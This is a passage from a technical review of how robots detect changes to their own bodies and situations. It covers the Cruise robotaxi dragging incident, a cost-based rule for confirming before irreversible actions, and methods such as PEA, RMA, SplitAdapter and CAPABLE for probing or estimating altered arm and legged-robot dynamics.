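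Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, lists three errors that Exponent found: where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The error about the point of impact did the most harm. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the collision as a side impact. Because of an error in its map, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it. Cruise calls this a contributing factor, not a leading cause, but it means that pulling over would have achieved little even if the car really had been hit from the side.

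The error about the woman's position probably led to the one about the impact. The software classified the collision from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. It had last correctly identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. By then she was so close that the car's bodywork hid much of her from the lidar, which made the diagnosis least reliable when the car hit a person, the case where it mattered most.

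### What the car could have noticed

The car had evidence that a person might be underneath it. It had braked for an object in the road ahead, and its software treated any unidentified object there as a possible pedestrian. After the impact, a camera on the car's left side continuously showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them.

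The spinning wheel was a command-response mismatch, because it turned at a speed equivalent to perhaps 20 mph while the car never exceeded 7.7 mph. The software recognised that the car was not moving properly and stopped it, but did not work out why the wheel was slipping. Without that stop, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. However, the movement that produced the mismatch also caused the harm. The mismatch appeared about two seconds after the car started to move, and the car stopped seven seconds after the pullover began.

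Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. A routine self-test that looked for broken parts would presumably have found the car healthy.

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again, though nothing required it to move so soon. Stopping in a traffic lane at night carries some risk, since another vehicle may hit the car or it may hold up an ambulance. But remote staff connected within about three seconds of the stop and could see that the car had hit someone. They reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging altogether. Firefighters and police arrived eight minutes after the crash and asked the staff to keep the car where it was.

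Staff looking through the car's cameras are only partly independent of its software, because a blocked or damaged camera gives both bad information. Here the cameras recorded what mattered but the software failed to interpret it, and a person can correct that kind of mistake.

San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work, which gave Cruise a reason to keep its cars moving. Koopman suggests that the pullover may have been a response to this criticism, although the investigation explains it only as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. As Koopman points out, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car can meet it without reaching the lowest available risk or ensuring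 the safety of a person under its wheels.

Before the impact, the car waited too long to brake. According to Exponent's figures, it could have avoided touching the woman by braking the moment she entered its lane. It sent the braking command about half a second later, after covering roughly two-thirds of the distance to her. Cruise's summary says the car "unavoidably struck her", which is fair only if one allows for a realistic delay in braking. Koopman accepts that some delay may be necessary, and that a car that reacts faster may also brake for obstacles that aren't there.

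Moving off after the collision required more evidence than braking did. A car that brakes for a plastic bag can usually speed up again, though a following driver may run into it, whereas driving off with someone underneath causes an injury that cannot be undone. The robotaxi was therefore right to brake for an object its software could not identify, but wrong to move off when the software had lost track of that object. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be beneath it.

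### Confirming before an irreversible action

Both accidents suggest that a robot should confirm its situation before it takes a protective step it cannot undo, and that the confirmation should come from sources that do not fail together. How much confirmation it needs depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot's belief is false, $H_{\text{wrong}}$ the harm from acting on a false belief, and $H_{\text{wait}}$ the harm from holding back when the belief is true. Acting at once is the better choice only if

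$$q \, H_{\text{wrong}} < (1-q) \, H_{\text{wait}}$$

If a mid-air shutdown is 100,000 times as bad as letting the propellers spin for a few unnecessary seconds after landing, the drone should cut its motors only when the chance that it is still flying is below about one in 100,000.

The table shows how different landing rules would perform with invented error rates. Each sensor falsely reports a landing once in 1,000 flights and misses a real one once in 100, and the sensors fail independently.

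| Rule for shutting down | False shutdowns per million flights | Missed landings per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Two sensors, both agree | 1 | 19,900 |
| Three sensors, any two agree | 3 | about 300 |

A single sensor is a hundred times too unreliable for this drone. Requiring two sensors to agree is reliable enough, but it almost doubles the number of landings the drone fails to detect, and each missed landing leaves it on its pad with the propellers turning. Adding a third sensor is also reliable enough and removes most of that problem.

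If a single fault, such as a bad software update, also made every sensor falsely report a landing once in 10,000 flights, false shutdowns would rise to about 100 per million under both of the stricter rules, ten times the acceptable rate. Adding more sensors with the same weakness would not lower that rate. Engineers therefore need to look for anything that could corrupt all the readings at once, including the software that combines them.

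The extra sensors add cost and weight, need inspection, and disagree with one another more often. With the error rates above, at least one of three sensors misses the landing on about 3% of flights, so the drone needs a rule for those cases and its operators have to decide whether to ground it for repairs. A robotaxi that waits for remote staff blocks a lane after many minor scrapes, and its operator needs enough staff to answer within seconds. Koopman thinks a brief wait is worthwhile despite public pressure to clear the road.

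The same comparison of harms sometimes favours acting on a single report. If a propeller has caught someone's sleeve, the drone should stop its motors at once, provided it is low enough to survive the drop. A car that has stalled on a railway crossing may have to move before anyone can check underneath it. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which situations justify skipping confirmation, and the robot has to recognise them with the same sensors that may already have misled it.

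## An unseen load on a robot arm, and measuring it before the task

A robot arm that has not started its task can test itself for a second or two before it touches anything, which is easier than judging its situation mid-operation, as the delivery drones and the robotaxi had to. Liu and colleagues built a method on this idea called PEA (Probe, Estimate, Act). It uses active probing, as Ingenuity did before each flight. The arm makes a few small movements in free space, and software uses them to estimate how the arm responds, then adjusts every command that a frozen policy sends. In simulation, this recovered most of the success lost to a hidden load or a retuned controller. It lowered success under a few other changes, and some simpler estimators lowered it far more than the fault itself did.

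### Why the first image does not help

A moved camera changes every image the policy receives, including the first. Liu and colleagues call this a visual shift. An actuation shift changes only how commands become motion. Its causes include a load on the gripper, a delay in the control loop and a retuned controller. The first image cannot reveal an actuation shift because the arm has not moved yet. Cosmos-Policy, the main policy in the tests, normally sends 16 commands (0.8 seconds of movement) before it receives another image.

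Cosmos-Policy is a network with two billion parameters that predicts future camera images along with its actions. On its original robot, it succeeded 98% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks such as picking up one particular bowl and putting it on a plate. With a controller three times as stiff, each command moved the arm too far and success fell to 15%. With a constant downward force of 30 N on the gripper, about the weight of 3 kg, success fell to 9%. This load was simulated only as a force, so it lacked the inertia that made the long tool in the earlier example hard to stop.

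Later images do show that the arm is in the wrong place, and this seems to be enough for a policy to correct small errors. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed eleven properties of the robot's hardware and set-up, each at five levels of severity. The eight policies tested on every suite averaged 93% success on the unchanged robot, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. They still averaged 91% when commands came out 20% too strong or too weak, which the paper attributes to the policy using each new image to correct the previous error. Cosmos-Policy was more sensitive than most, and an error of 50% cut its success to 62%. Moving the main camera gave the worst result at the middle level (45%), which shows that visible changes can do more harm than hidden ones.

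Two other results help explain why these policies cope badly with a changed body, and the first concerns the control rate. At the 20 commands per second used in training, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested displacement before the next command arrives, so the policies had learned to command much larger displacements than they needed. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64%, but the policies still commanded displacements that were too large, and average success fell to 15%. Their implicit self-model thus included an undocumented quirk of the controller.

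Cui and colleagues also added noise to the hand position reported to the policies, and at the middle level it made no difference. When they instead fed 2 cm of noise to the controller, so that the arm moved wrongly, the success rate of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 96% to 47%. Most of the policies seem to locate the arm by camera and largely ignore its reported position, even though that position is their best evidence that the arm is not moving as commanded.

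### A probe that takes a second and a half

PEA describes each of the arm's six directions of movement (three of translation and three of rotation) with the same short equation:

$$\Delta x_t \approx k \, g \, a_{t-\delta} + \beta$$

Here $a$ is the command, $\Delta x_t$ is the motion in one control step and $k$ is the motion a healthy arm makes for a full command, about 12 mm for translation. The probe has to find the gain $g$ (the strength of the response compared with a healthy arm's), the delay $\delta$ in control steps, and the drift $\beta$ (a constant motion that an outside force adds at every step).

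The probe lasts 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The arm settles for two steps. Then, for each direction in turn, it pushes one way at half command for two steps and back for two steps. In the last four steps, it closes and opens the empty gripper.

The forward and backward commands for each direction add up to zero, so an arm without drift should end the probe roughly where it began, whatever its gain or delay. Any net displacement therefore comes from drift, and dividing it by the number of steps gives $\beta$. In the simulated tests, forces of 15 and 30 N left the gripper 5.1 and 10.9 cm from its starting point, compared with less than 2 cm in every other condition.

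The same property keeps drift from affecting the gain estimate. The software multiplies the measured response by a healthy arm's recorded response at each step and adds up the products. A constant drift adds as much to this sum during the forward push as it removes during the backward push. To find the delay, the software repeats the calculation with the healthy response shifted by zero, one, two and three steps and keeps the shift that accounts for the most motion.

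Suppose a half command moves a healthy arm 6 mm per step, so the four pushes produce +6, +6, −6 and −6 mm. The changed arm moves +7.6, +7.6, −11.6 and −11.6 mm. These add up to −8 mm, so the drift is −2 mm per step. Subtracting the drift leaves +9.6, +9.6, −9.6 and −9.6 mm, which is 1.6 times the healthy response.

To correct for a gain of 1.6, PEA divides each command by 1.6. If the policy outputs 0.4, PEA sends the arm 0.25, and 0.25 × 1.6 gives the intended 0.4. In this example PEA would also add about 0.10 to cancel the drift. PEA cannot undo a delay, because the policy chooses each chunk only after seeing the latest image, so it holds the arm for the length of the delay after each chunk. The next image then shows where the chunk ended.

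Real controllers do not follow the equation exactly. Doubling a command roughly doubled the arm's translation but increased its rotation only 1.3 to 1.7 times. The team corrected for this by fitting a curve for each direction to 800 practice probes with known gains, which cut the average gain error from 6.4% to 3.2%. PEA does not require retraining the policy, but it first needs recordings of how the arm responds when it is working normally and when its gains are known.

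### What the measurement recovered

The main test used six changes absent from the practice data: a softer and a stiffer controller, two loads and two delays. With the estimator, Cosmos-Policy's average success rate on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 61.0% to 89.7%. The unmodified estimator also raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 63.5% to 89.0%. It barely lowered success on a robot with none of these changes.

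Two of the six conditions account for about four fifths of the improvement with Cosmos-Policy. Success rose from 15% to 96% with the stiffer controller and from 9% to 65% under the 30 N load. The load probably remained difficult because estimating it correctly does not make the arm stronger. A sag of 10.9 cm over 30 steps is 3.6 mm per step, so the arm uses about 0.3 of a full command to hold itself up, which leaves only 0.7 for lifting.

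Liu and colleagues also tried a random probe of the same length, which moved in several directions at once and reached 66.5% on the six changes. A random calibration of 500 steps reached 71.8%. The team built both to imitate the evidence that two published systems collect, so the scores are not a good measure of those systems as a whole. Mixing directions is fairly clearly the reason for the difference, because it makes one direction's uneven response hard to separate from another's. With the same estimator and probes of equal length, the average gain error was 1.8% for the probe that moved in one direction at a time and about 13 to 15% for probes that mixed directions.

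Varied training, the alternative from the first section, did even worse. The team trained Cosmos-Policy further on arms with gains from 0.7 to 2.0 and gave it no probe. On the six new changes it reached 49.5%, compared with 61.0% for the policy without the extra training. Even on new combinations of the gain and camera changes it had trained on, it improved only from 42.8% to 46.2%. A policy that fully compensated would halve its commands when the gain doubled, but this one reduced them by roughly 30%, apparently a compromise.

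Other experiments show more benefit from varied training, at least within the range of conditions it covers. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of the π0 policy retrained for robustness succeeded 53.3% of the time under disturbed commands, compared with 45.0% for the original. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on altered scenes and camera views. The extra training raised success with a moved camera from 59% to 79%, but on hidden changes the two versions differed by at most about one percentage point. Varied training can teach a policy to handle visible differences, but it can't supply measurements the policy never receives.

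The only hardware test was small. An AgileX PiPER arm with a 200 g weight attached to its end had to place one cube beside another. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without PEA and 8 of 10 with it. If PEA made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six (p = 0.17). The same success rates over 20 trials each would have given p ≈ 0.02, so getting a firmer answer would have taken little extra time.

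The recorded heights support the explanation better than the success counts do. In one run of each kind, the arm carried the cube at 19.4 cm without the weight, 17.0 cm with it, and 19.0 cm with the weight and PEA. The lower path made the cube hit its target. But the full version of PEA also includes an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that helps the policy handle moved cameras. The team had trained the adapter on further episodes from this same arm, so the probe may not account for all of the improvement.

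### When a wrong estimate is worse than none

Each row of the table compares a robot that used an estimator with the same robot left uncorrected. The policy is Cosmos-Policy and the tasks are from LIBERO-Spatial, unless otherwise noted in the condition.

| Estimator | Condition | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain only | Commands delayed by one step | 98% | 0% |
| Gain only | Commands delayed by two steps | 92% | 0% |
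| PEA without adapter | Softer controller, LIBERO-Goal | 79% | 62% |
| PEA with adapter | Softer controller, LIBERO-Goal | 79% | 55% |
| PEA with adapter | Horizontal commands rotated by 30° | 27% | 14% |
| PEA with adapter | Objects 100 times heavier, plus gain and camera changes, LIBERO-Object | 56% | 37% |
| Random calibration, 500 steps | Healthy robot | 98% | 74% |
| Worst of seven methods that adapt during the task | Healthy robot, four LIBERO suites | 95% | 47.5% |

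The gain-only estimator used the same well-designed probe as PEA but had no term for delay. Consider an ideal arm that receives the commands forward, forward, back, back and responds two steps late. It stands still during the first two commands and moves forward during the two backward ones. An estimator that averages how well motion agrees with command gets (0 + 0 − 1 − 1) / 4, or −0.5. This value would mean that the arm moves backwards at half strength, so the correction doubles and reverses every command. With a delay of one step, the average is 0.25, and the correction multiplies every command by four. Delays of 50 or 100 milliseconds had barely affected the uncorrected policy. Across the six new changes, this estimator lowered average success from 61.0% to 38.0%.

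A longer delay does need a remedy. In a pilot test by Cui and colleagues, a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of their benchmark because, in these slow tasks, software can remove the problem without estimating anything, by waiting for the arm to settle before getting a new plan from the policy.

PEA's equation is also missing terms. It treats a softer controller as a mixture of lower gain and delay, which may fit a short push but be wrong for the longer movements of a real task. It has no term for rotated commands, where a forward command moves the arm partly sideways. The probe recorded this sideways motion, which is half as large as the intended forward push at a rotation of 30°, but PEA uses only the forward motion to estimate forward gain. A check for unexplained motion would probably have caught the error, and Liu and colleagues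 suggest checking that the model fits before correcting anything.

PEA does not handle loads that change during the task. When the team gradually increased a downward force from zero to 30 N, PEA had found almost nothing to correct at the start, and success stayed about the same. Picking up a heavy workpiece also changes the load during the task, so a probe beforehand cannot replace estimation while the arm is working.

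The last two rows of the table concern robots with nothing wrong. Of the seven existing methods that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, six lowered success on an unchanged robot. The most effective of them on changed robots raised success there from 33.0% to 52.3% but lowered it from 95.0% to 81.3% on unchanged ones. If a fraction $p$ of jobs starts with a changed robot, the method pays only when

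$$19.3\,p > 13.7\,(1-p)$$

The robot would have to be in a changed condition for more than about 42% of its jobs, and few operators would keep using a robot in that state. Zhang and colleagues' method, RoboAda, avoids most of this harm by including "nothing has changed" among its possible explanations.

Probing also requires space. In the main simulated tests, the software restored the scene to its exact state before the probe, which no real robot can do. In a separate test, the arm drove itself back to within 2 mm of its start in at most 25 further steps and moved no objects. But during the probe, the gripper strayed about 11 cm from its start under the 30 N load, compared with 2 cm on a healthy arm. If an engineer allows only enough clearance for a healthy arm's probe, a faulty arm may hit something.

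### Rotated mountings and new grippers

A rotated mounting is a common version of the fault that PEA cannot represent. If an installer turns an arm's base by 15° and nobody updates the software, a command to move 10 cm forward ends about 2.6 cm to one side. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, measured such errors with six short pushes, one each way along three axes. Their method records motion in all three directions after every push and fits a matrix $M$ that turns commands into motion. With $M_0$, the matrix for the original robot, the corrected command is

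$$a' = M^{-1} M_0 \, a$$

The 15° rotation had reduced four policies' successes to between 18 and 74 out of 120, and the correction raised them to between 87 and 114. The method needs the original robot's response for comparison, so someone must run the same six pushes on that robot or a simulation of it.

A fifth policy, X-VLA, managed 114 of 120 with no correction. The other four output small relative movements, whose errors can add up. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, so the controller can keep reducing the remaining error. Engineers can therefore reduce the need for self-measurement by choosing this type of command. Cui and colleagues found the same advantage under rotated commands, but they also found that X-VLA was among the policies most sensitive to a moved camera. The policies also differ in training, so the type of command may not fully explain the difference in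 results.

New grippers were much harder. None of the five policies succeeded in more than 30 of 120 episodes with any of three industrial grippers, although a scripted program could lift the bowl with each one. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues made the original gripper look like a new one, and then made the new gripper look like the original. The new appearance reduced success more for X-VLA and π0.5, while the new gripper's physical properties reduced it more for GR00T and τ0. Comparing camera images before the task could rank the visual risk, but it missed the failures caused by physical differences.

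In *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action*, the same three researchers (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) then built a system that measures more of the robot before it starts the task. They tested it in simulated work cells with different grippers, mountings, arms and cameras. The robot first makes small movements to learn which way each command moves it. It measures how far its jaws open and how long they take to settle, and touches the table to find its height. It works out where the camera is by watching its own fingertips from many positions. Language models then choose the object and destination, and ordinary geometric software plans the grasp.

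In 18 cells with a new gripper or a rotated base, the system succeeded in 268 of 360 episodes, while the best of eight VLAs succeeded in 76. The researchers had refined the system after seeing an earlier version's results in these cells, so the earlier version's 230 successes are a fairer comparison, and they are still three times the best VLA's total. In the original cell, five of the VLAs did better than the refined system's 85% success rate, and the best two reached 95%.

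This result depends on the system having a depth camera and a gripper with parallel jaws. The VLAs had no depth camera. When the researchers replaced the system's measured depth with estimates from ordinary images, its successes in three test cells fell from 50 of 60 to 20. With a gripper whose fingertips close along an arc, the system failed all 20 episodes, while the VLAs succeeded in up to 6.

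Recalibrating helped with only some changes. With the base rotated by 90°, the system scored 0 of 20 using its calibration from the original cell and 19 of 20 after recalibrating. When only the gripper changed, it scored 17 with the old calibration and 15 with the new one, so most of its advantage with grippers probably came from planning with measured depth.

A full calibration took between 2,200 and 6,500 simulator steps, which is about two to five and a half minutes if each step lasts 50 milliseconds. Before later tasks, the robot ran a check of fewer than 90 steps to see whether the old measurements still held, and it kept them in 74 of 76 cases. This approach suits a robot whose mounting rarely changes, because it seldom has to repeat the full calibration and the check takes only a few seconds.

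### The working end of a tool

A robot arm can follow its commands exactly and still fail with a new tool because its software has not identified which part of the tool should touch the object. *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to look for that part in simulation before the real robot moves. In one example, the agent had to lift a ring with an unfamiliar hook. The first contact point it tried missed the ring, and another let the ring slide off. After more tests, the agent chose a flat part near the tip and kept that part level. On three real-world tasks with tools, the system's success rate was 30.7 percentage points higher than that of π0.5.

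The method needs demonstrations with a few familiar tools, depth images of the new tool, and calibrated cameras. It describes a tool by its shape and position, so the robot would still need a physical test to measure the tool's weight.

*Know Your Body* describes KnowBody, which gives a general-purpose vision-language model a written description of the robot that the model can query and revise. The model's weights stay fixed. Engineers supply the robot's joint layout and motion limits, along with one recording of the arm doing an unrelated task (putting bread into a basket). From the recording, the software learns how hand movements shift the image from the wrist camera. The finger geometry comes from separate measurements. If the evidence does not cover a question, the answer is "unknown".

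KnowBody's description separates permanent parts, such as the fingers, from temporary ones, such as a held pen. Suppose the pen's tip is 12 cm below the point the robot's commands control, so the robot must bring that point to 12 cm above the paper to touch it. If the pen then slips 1 cm up into the grip, the same command leaves the tip 1 cm above the paper. After a new grasp, KnowBody can discard the old pen offset and keep its stored information about the fingers. When no ink appears, it checks whether the arm made the requested movement before attributing the failure to the grip, the contact or the pen.

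In the main test, a Franka arm tried to place a toy duck in a box, push an apple, write a digit and pour water. It completed 12 of 16 trials with KnowBody and 4 of 16 with the same AI model in an ordinary agent program. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. KnowBody did better on all four tasks, though each system had only four trials per task. On the simplest task, placing the duck, a version of π0.5 trained on this type of robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, so a written body description seems to matter more for unfamiliar tool use than for ordinary picking and placing.

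The researchers had switched off lasting revisions for that comparison. In a separate test with revisions switched on, the number of decisions per successful run fell by 29 to 53% between the first and fifth successes on each task. That count excludes failed attempts in between, and the robot's body stayed the same throughout. The experiments therefore support having an explicit description more strongly than they support revising it after a change. KnowBody is also slow, and successful pours averaged 67 model decisions. The method therefore suits a changed grip on a pen better than a load that could make the arm hit something within a second.

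## A failed joint, and estimating what remains while the task runs

When a joint seizes halfway through a task, the robot may have no safe moment for the kind of test pushes PEA makes beforehand. The arm might be holding a plate inside a drawer, for example. But software can estimate what the robot can still do from the commands it receives during the task and how it moves in response. Researchers first showed this convincingly on walking robots, and by 2026 several groups had applied it to arms with failed joints. One system, CAPABLE, raised a simulated arm's success rate with a locked joint from 25% to 59%, but it has no rule for abandoning a task.

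### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a 12 kg four-legged robot in two stages, entirely in simulation.

In the first stage, the simulator gives the walking policy 17 numbers that a real robot would not have: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the height of the terrain. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy takes as an extra input while it learns to walk by trial and error. Because the policy and the small network learn together, the eight numbers come to describe how the robot should change its walk.

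In the second stage, another network learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and commands. The simulator can calculate the right answers, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The simulated robot walks using the network's estimates, which are bad at first and make the robot stumble, so the network also learns from examples of stumbling.

On the real robot, the policy sends commands 100 times a second and the estimate updates 10 times a second. After a sudden change, the half-second history mixes old and new behaviour until the old part drops out. The robot walks about 17 cm in that time at its target speed of 0.35 m/s. Kumar and colleagues report that the whole adaptation takes under a second, whereas an earlier method that searched for good settings on the robot itself needed four to eight minutes of walking data.

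The robot had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but it carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. With the estimator switched off, it mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward.

In a simulated test, the load, friction and motor strength changed about once a second. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, while the same policy without the estimator succeeded in 52.1%. A policy trained to cope with all the variations without estimating them reached 62.4%. Giving the policy the true values of the eight numbers raised success to 76.2%, so errors in the estimate lowered success by less than three percentage points.

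A version that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly reached only 56.5%. As with the wrist that drooped under a new tool, it may not be possible to tell the cause from the motion. The walking policy doesn't need to identify the cause if a heavy load and weak motors require the same change in gait.

The robot had no camera, and its history covered only ground its feet had already touched. It sometimes fell at sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

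### A box heavier than any in training

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SplitAdapter*, brought this approach to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, which had to walk up to a box, lift it, carry it 4 m and put it down. Their policy stays frozen while two small networks read its last 50 steps. One estimates the box's mass and whether the robot is holding it, and the other summarises any remaining difference in how the robot moves. The networks' outputs adjust the signals inside the policy. They used two networks because a single summary can fail to distinguish a heavy box from a weak motor.

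The training boxes weighed between 0.5 and 5 kg. With a 6 kg box in simulation, SplitAdapter completed 28 of 30 trials, an adapter with a single summary completed 18, and the unadapted policy completed 15. The split may account for only part of this improvement, because a version of SplitAdapter that kept the mass estimate but used a single summary completed 24. The four-trial difference between that version and the full SplitAdapter would appear by chance about one time in four.

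On the real robot, SplitAdapter completed 8 of 9 trials with the 6 kg box, and the unadapted policy completed 2 of 9. The unadapted policy lifted the box in six trials, but in most of those six it then lost its grip, posture or balance, so a successful lift is poor evidence that a robot can carry the load. The mass estimate also settles only after the box has left the ground, too late to inform the decision to lift. An external motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the box, so these trials did not test how well the robot would estimate those positions itself.

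### How CAPABLE handles a locked joint

When a joint seizes, the robot loses the use of it completely, whereas an unfamiliar load changes how every joint responds. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) considers an arm whose motor stalls as it puts a plate into a drawer. The VLA controlling the arm still detects the plate and the drawer, and it keeps issuing commands that would be right for a healthy arm, so the arm keeps moving but never gets the plate into the drawer.

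The arm in their tests is a Franka Panda with seven joints. Placing a hand at a given position and angle takes only six, so the other joints can often make up for a locked one. The VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, is frozen and commands movements of the hand, eight at a time. CAPABLE adjusts each of these commands in five steps:

1. **Record each joint's history.** For every joint, the software keeps the last 16 control steps, about 0.8 seconds at the usual rate for these tasks. Each entry includes the joint's angle, speed and actual movement, the VLA's command, the command the arm received and the resulting movement of the hand.
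2. **Summarise each history with one shared network.** The same encoder, with the same weights, turns each joint's history into 32 numbers. Nobody tells it the joint's number or whether the joint is faulty.
3. **Add the arm's geometry.** The software combines each summary with the joint's present angle and speed, the current command and the joint's effect on the hand.
4. **Combine the joints.** Another network compares all seven joints and produces 64 numbers that describe what motions the arm can still make.
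5. **Correct the command.** A small policy, trained by trial and error with task success as its reward, adds a limited correction to the VLA's command.

The shared encoder should let the system handle a joint it has never seen fail. A stalled joint leaves a similar pattern in its history wherever it sits in the arm, because it keeps receiving commands without moving. A network that has learned this pattern from the first joint can recognise it in the third.

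The effect of a stall on the hand does depend on which joint it is, and this is where the geometry comes in. The Jacobian is a table, recalculated as the arm moves, of how much a small turn of each joint moves the hand. If joint $i$ turns by $\Delta q_i$, the hand moves by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx \sum_{i} J_i(q)\, \Delta q_i$$

where $J_i(q)$ is the joint's column in the table when the arm is in configuration $q$. Take a simplified straight arm with its shoulder 0.6 m from the hand and its elbow 0.3 m away. If both joints turn by 0.02 radians, the hand moves sideways by 12 + 6 = 18 mm. With the shoulder locked, it moves 6 mm. The elbow could supply the full 18 mm by turning 0.06 radians, but the hand would then rotate by 0.06 radians instead of 0.04. Another joint has to remove the extra rotation, or the plate arrives at the wrong angle.

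Training the encoder requires no fault labels because the training targets come from the robot's own sensors. The system uses each joint's history and the current command to predict how far that joint will turn in the next step. It also predicts how the hand will move. A third training term penalizes any mismatch between the hand's measured movement and the movement calculated from the predicted joint movements using the Jacobian. If the encoder doesn't represent a stalled joint, the predictions are bad, so training pushes it to represent the stall. These networks form a learned self-model of the damaged arm. During use, the estimate changes at every step with the network weights fixed.

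The correction can change the command in each direction by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. In this simulator, a full command moves a healthy arm's hand about 12 mm, so the correction can shift the hand by at most 1.2 mm per step, or 2.4 cm over a second. That is enough to bend a path gradually, but not to replace a large missing movement at once. It also cannot stop the arm. If the VLA commands 0.8 towards a table, the corrected command is still at least 0.7. The correction does not change the gripper's command.

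### Results on a joint it had never seen fail

Khoshnazar and colleagues trained CAPABLE with locks on four of the seven joints and tested it with a lock on a different joint, the third from the base. The table shows average success rates over 28 LIBERO tasks.

| Method | Healthy arm | Locked joint from training | Locked joint never seen failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected VLA | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
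| Classical redistribution | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Equal-sized unstructured network | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| CAPABLE | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |
| DEFT, told the fault | 89.7% | 70.1% | 62.8% |

Classical redistribution uses recent mismatch to estimate which joints still respond, then uses the Jacobian to shift the motion onto them. It lowered success on a healthy arm by almost ten points, perhaps because it treated ordinary lag as a fault. The unstructured network received the same histories, Jacobian and training as CAPABLE but processed all seven joints together. It scored 17 points lower than CAPABLE on the unseen joint, which is good evidence for processing the joints separately with shared weights.

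Other versions of CAPABLE support the same explanation. With a separate encoder for each joint, success on the unseen joint fell to 45.8%, even though this version had 50% more parameters. Without the prediction objective, it fell to 43.7%. Without any history, it fell to 39.4%, so geometry alone did not produce the result. The team also repeated the training six times on eight tasks, each time leaving out faults in a different joint. CAPABLE averaged 67.0% on the omitted joints, compared with 42.4% for the unstructured network.

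The 59.3% average would probably be lower on a random selection of tasks. The researchers began with 40 tasks and kept those on which the healthy VLA succeeded at least 80% of the time and could still sometimes succeed with one of the training locks. They did not use results from the third joint to choose tasks, so the comparison between methods is fair. CAPABLE's success rate also varied widely between task sets, at 73.3% on the LIBERO-Goal tasks and 45.2% on the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, where the uncorrected VLA reached 8.0%.

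The same trained networks then faced other faults in the third joint:

| Fault | Uncorrected VLA | Unstructured network | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that begins during the task | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| Extra damping | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Weakened motor | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Restricted range of movement | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

CAPABLE did worse than the unstructured network on the last two faults, although it still did much better than no correction. The gap for a weakened motor is small enough to be noise. Khoshnazar and colleagues suggest that both faults differ from the locks used in training: a weak motor produces part of the commanded movement, and a joint with a restricted range works normally until it reaches its limit. A 0.8-second history from the middle of the range would show nothing wrong. That would make the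 fault hard for either network to detect, but it doesn't explain why the unstructured one did better. Neither fault is unusual. For example, a motor that overheats or gets too little voltage may well weaken before it stops.

On a real Panda, CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the unstructured network in 13 of 30. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. On the joint that had never failed in training, CAPABLE succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the unstructured network in 4 of 10, but these are too few trials to tell whether CAPABLE is better there. The team did not report hardware trials of the uncorrected VLA.

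The researchers locked the arm's joints only in software, by holding the chosen joint's command at a fixed angle, because they expected physical resistance to trigger the Panda's protective reflex. A truly jammed joint might therefore have stopped the arm before CAPABLE could help. The experiment shows that the arm can work with six joints, but to get the same result after a mechanical jam, an operator would first have to decide when to override that protection.

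### When the arm could do it but the policy cannot

A robot with a locked joint may fail because the task has become impossible, or because its policy is sending the wrong commands for its changed body. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tried to separate these explanations by locking single joints, narrowing their range of motion or raising their friction.

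Friction was meant to be the clearest case, since it leaves every arm position geometrically within reach. Multiplying one joint's friction by 150 to 300 cut the success rate of the VLA π0.5 from 96.6% to between 61% and 55%, averaged over the seven joints. But for six of the seven joints, success at the highest friction was within 7 points of success with the joint fully locked. Those joints may have barely moved because the controller did not push hard enough.

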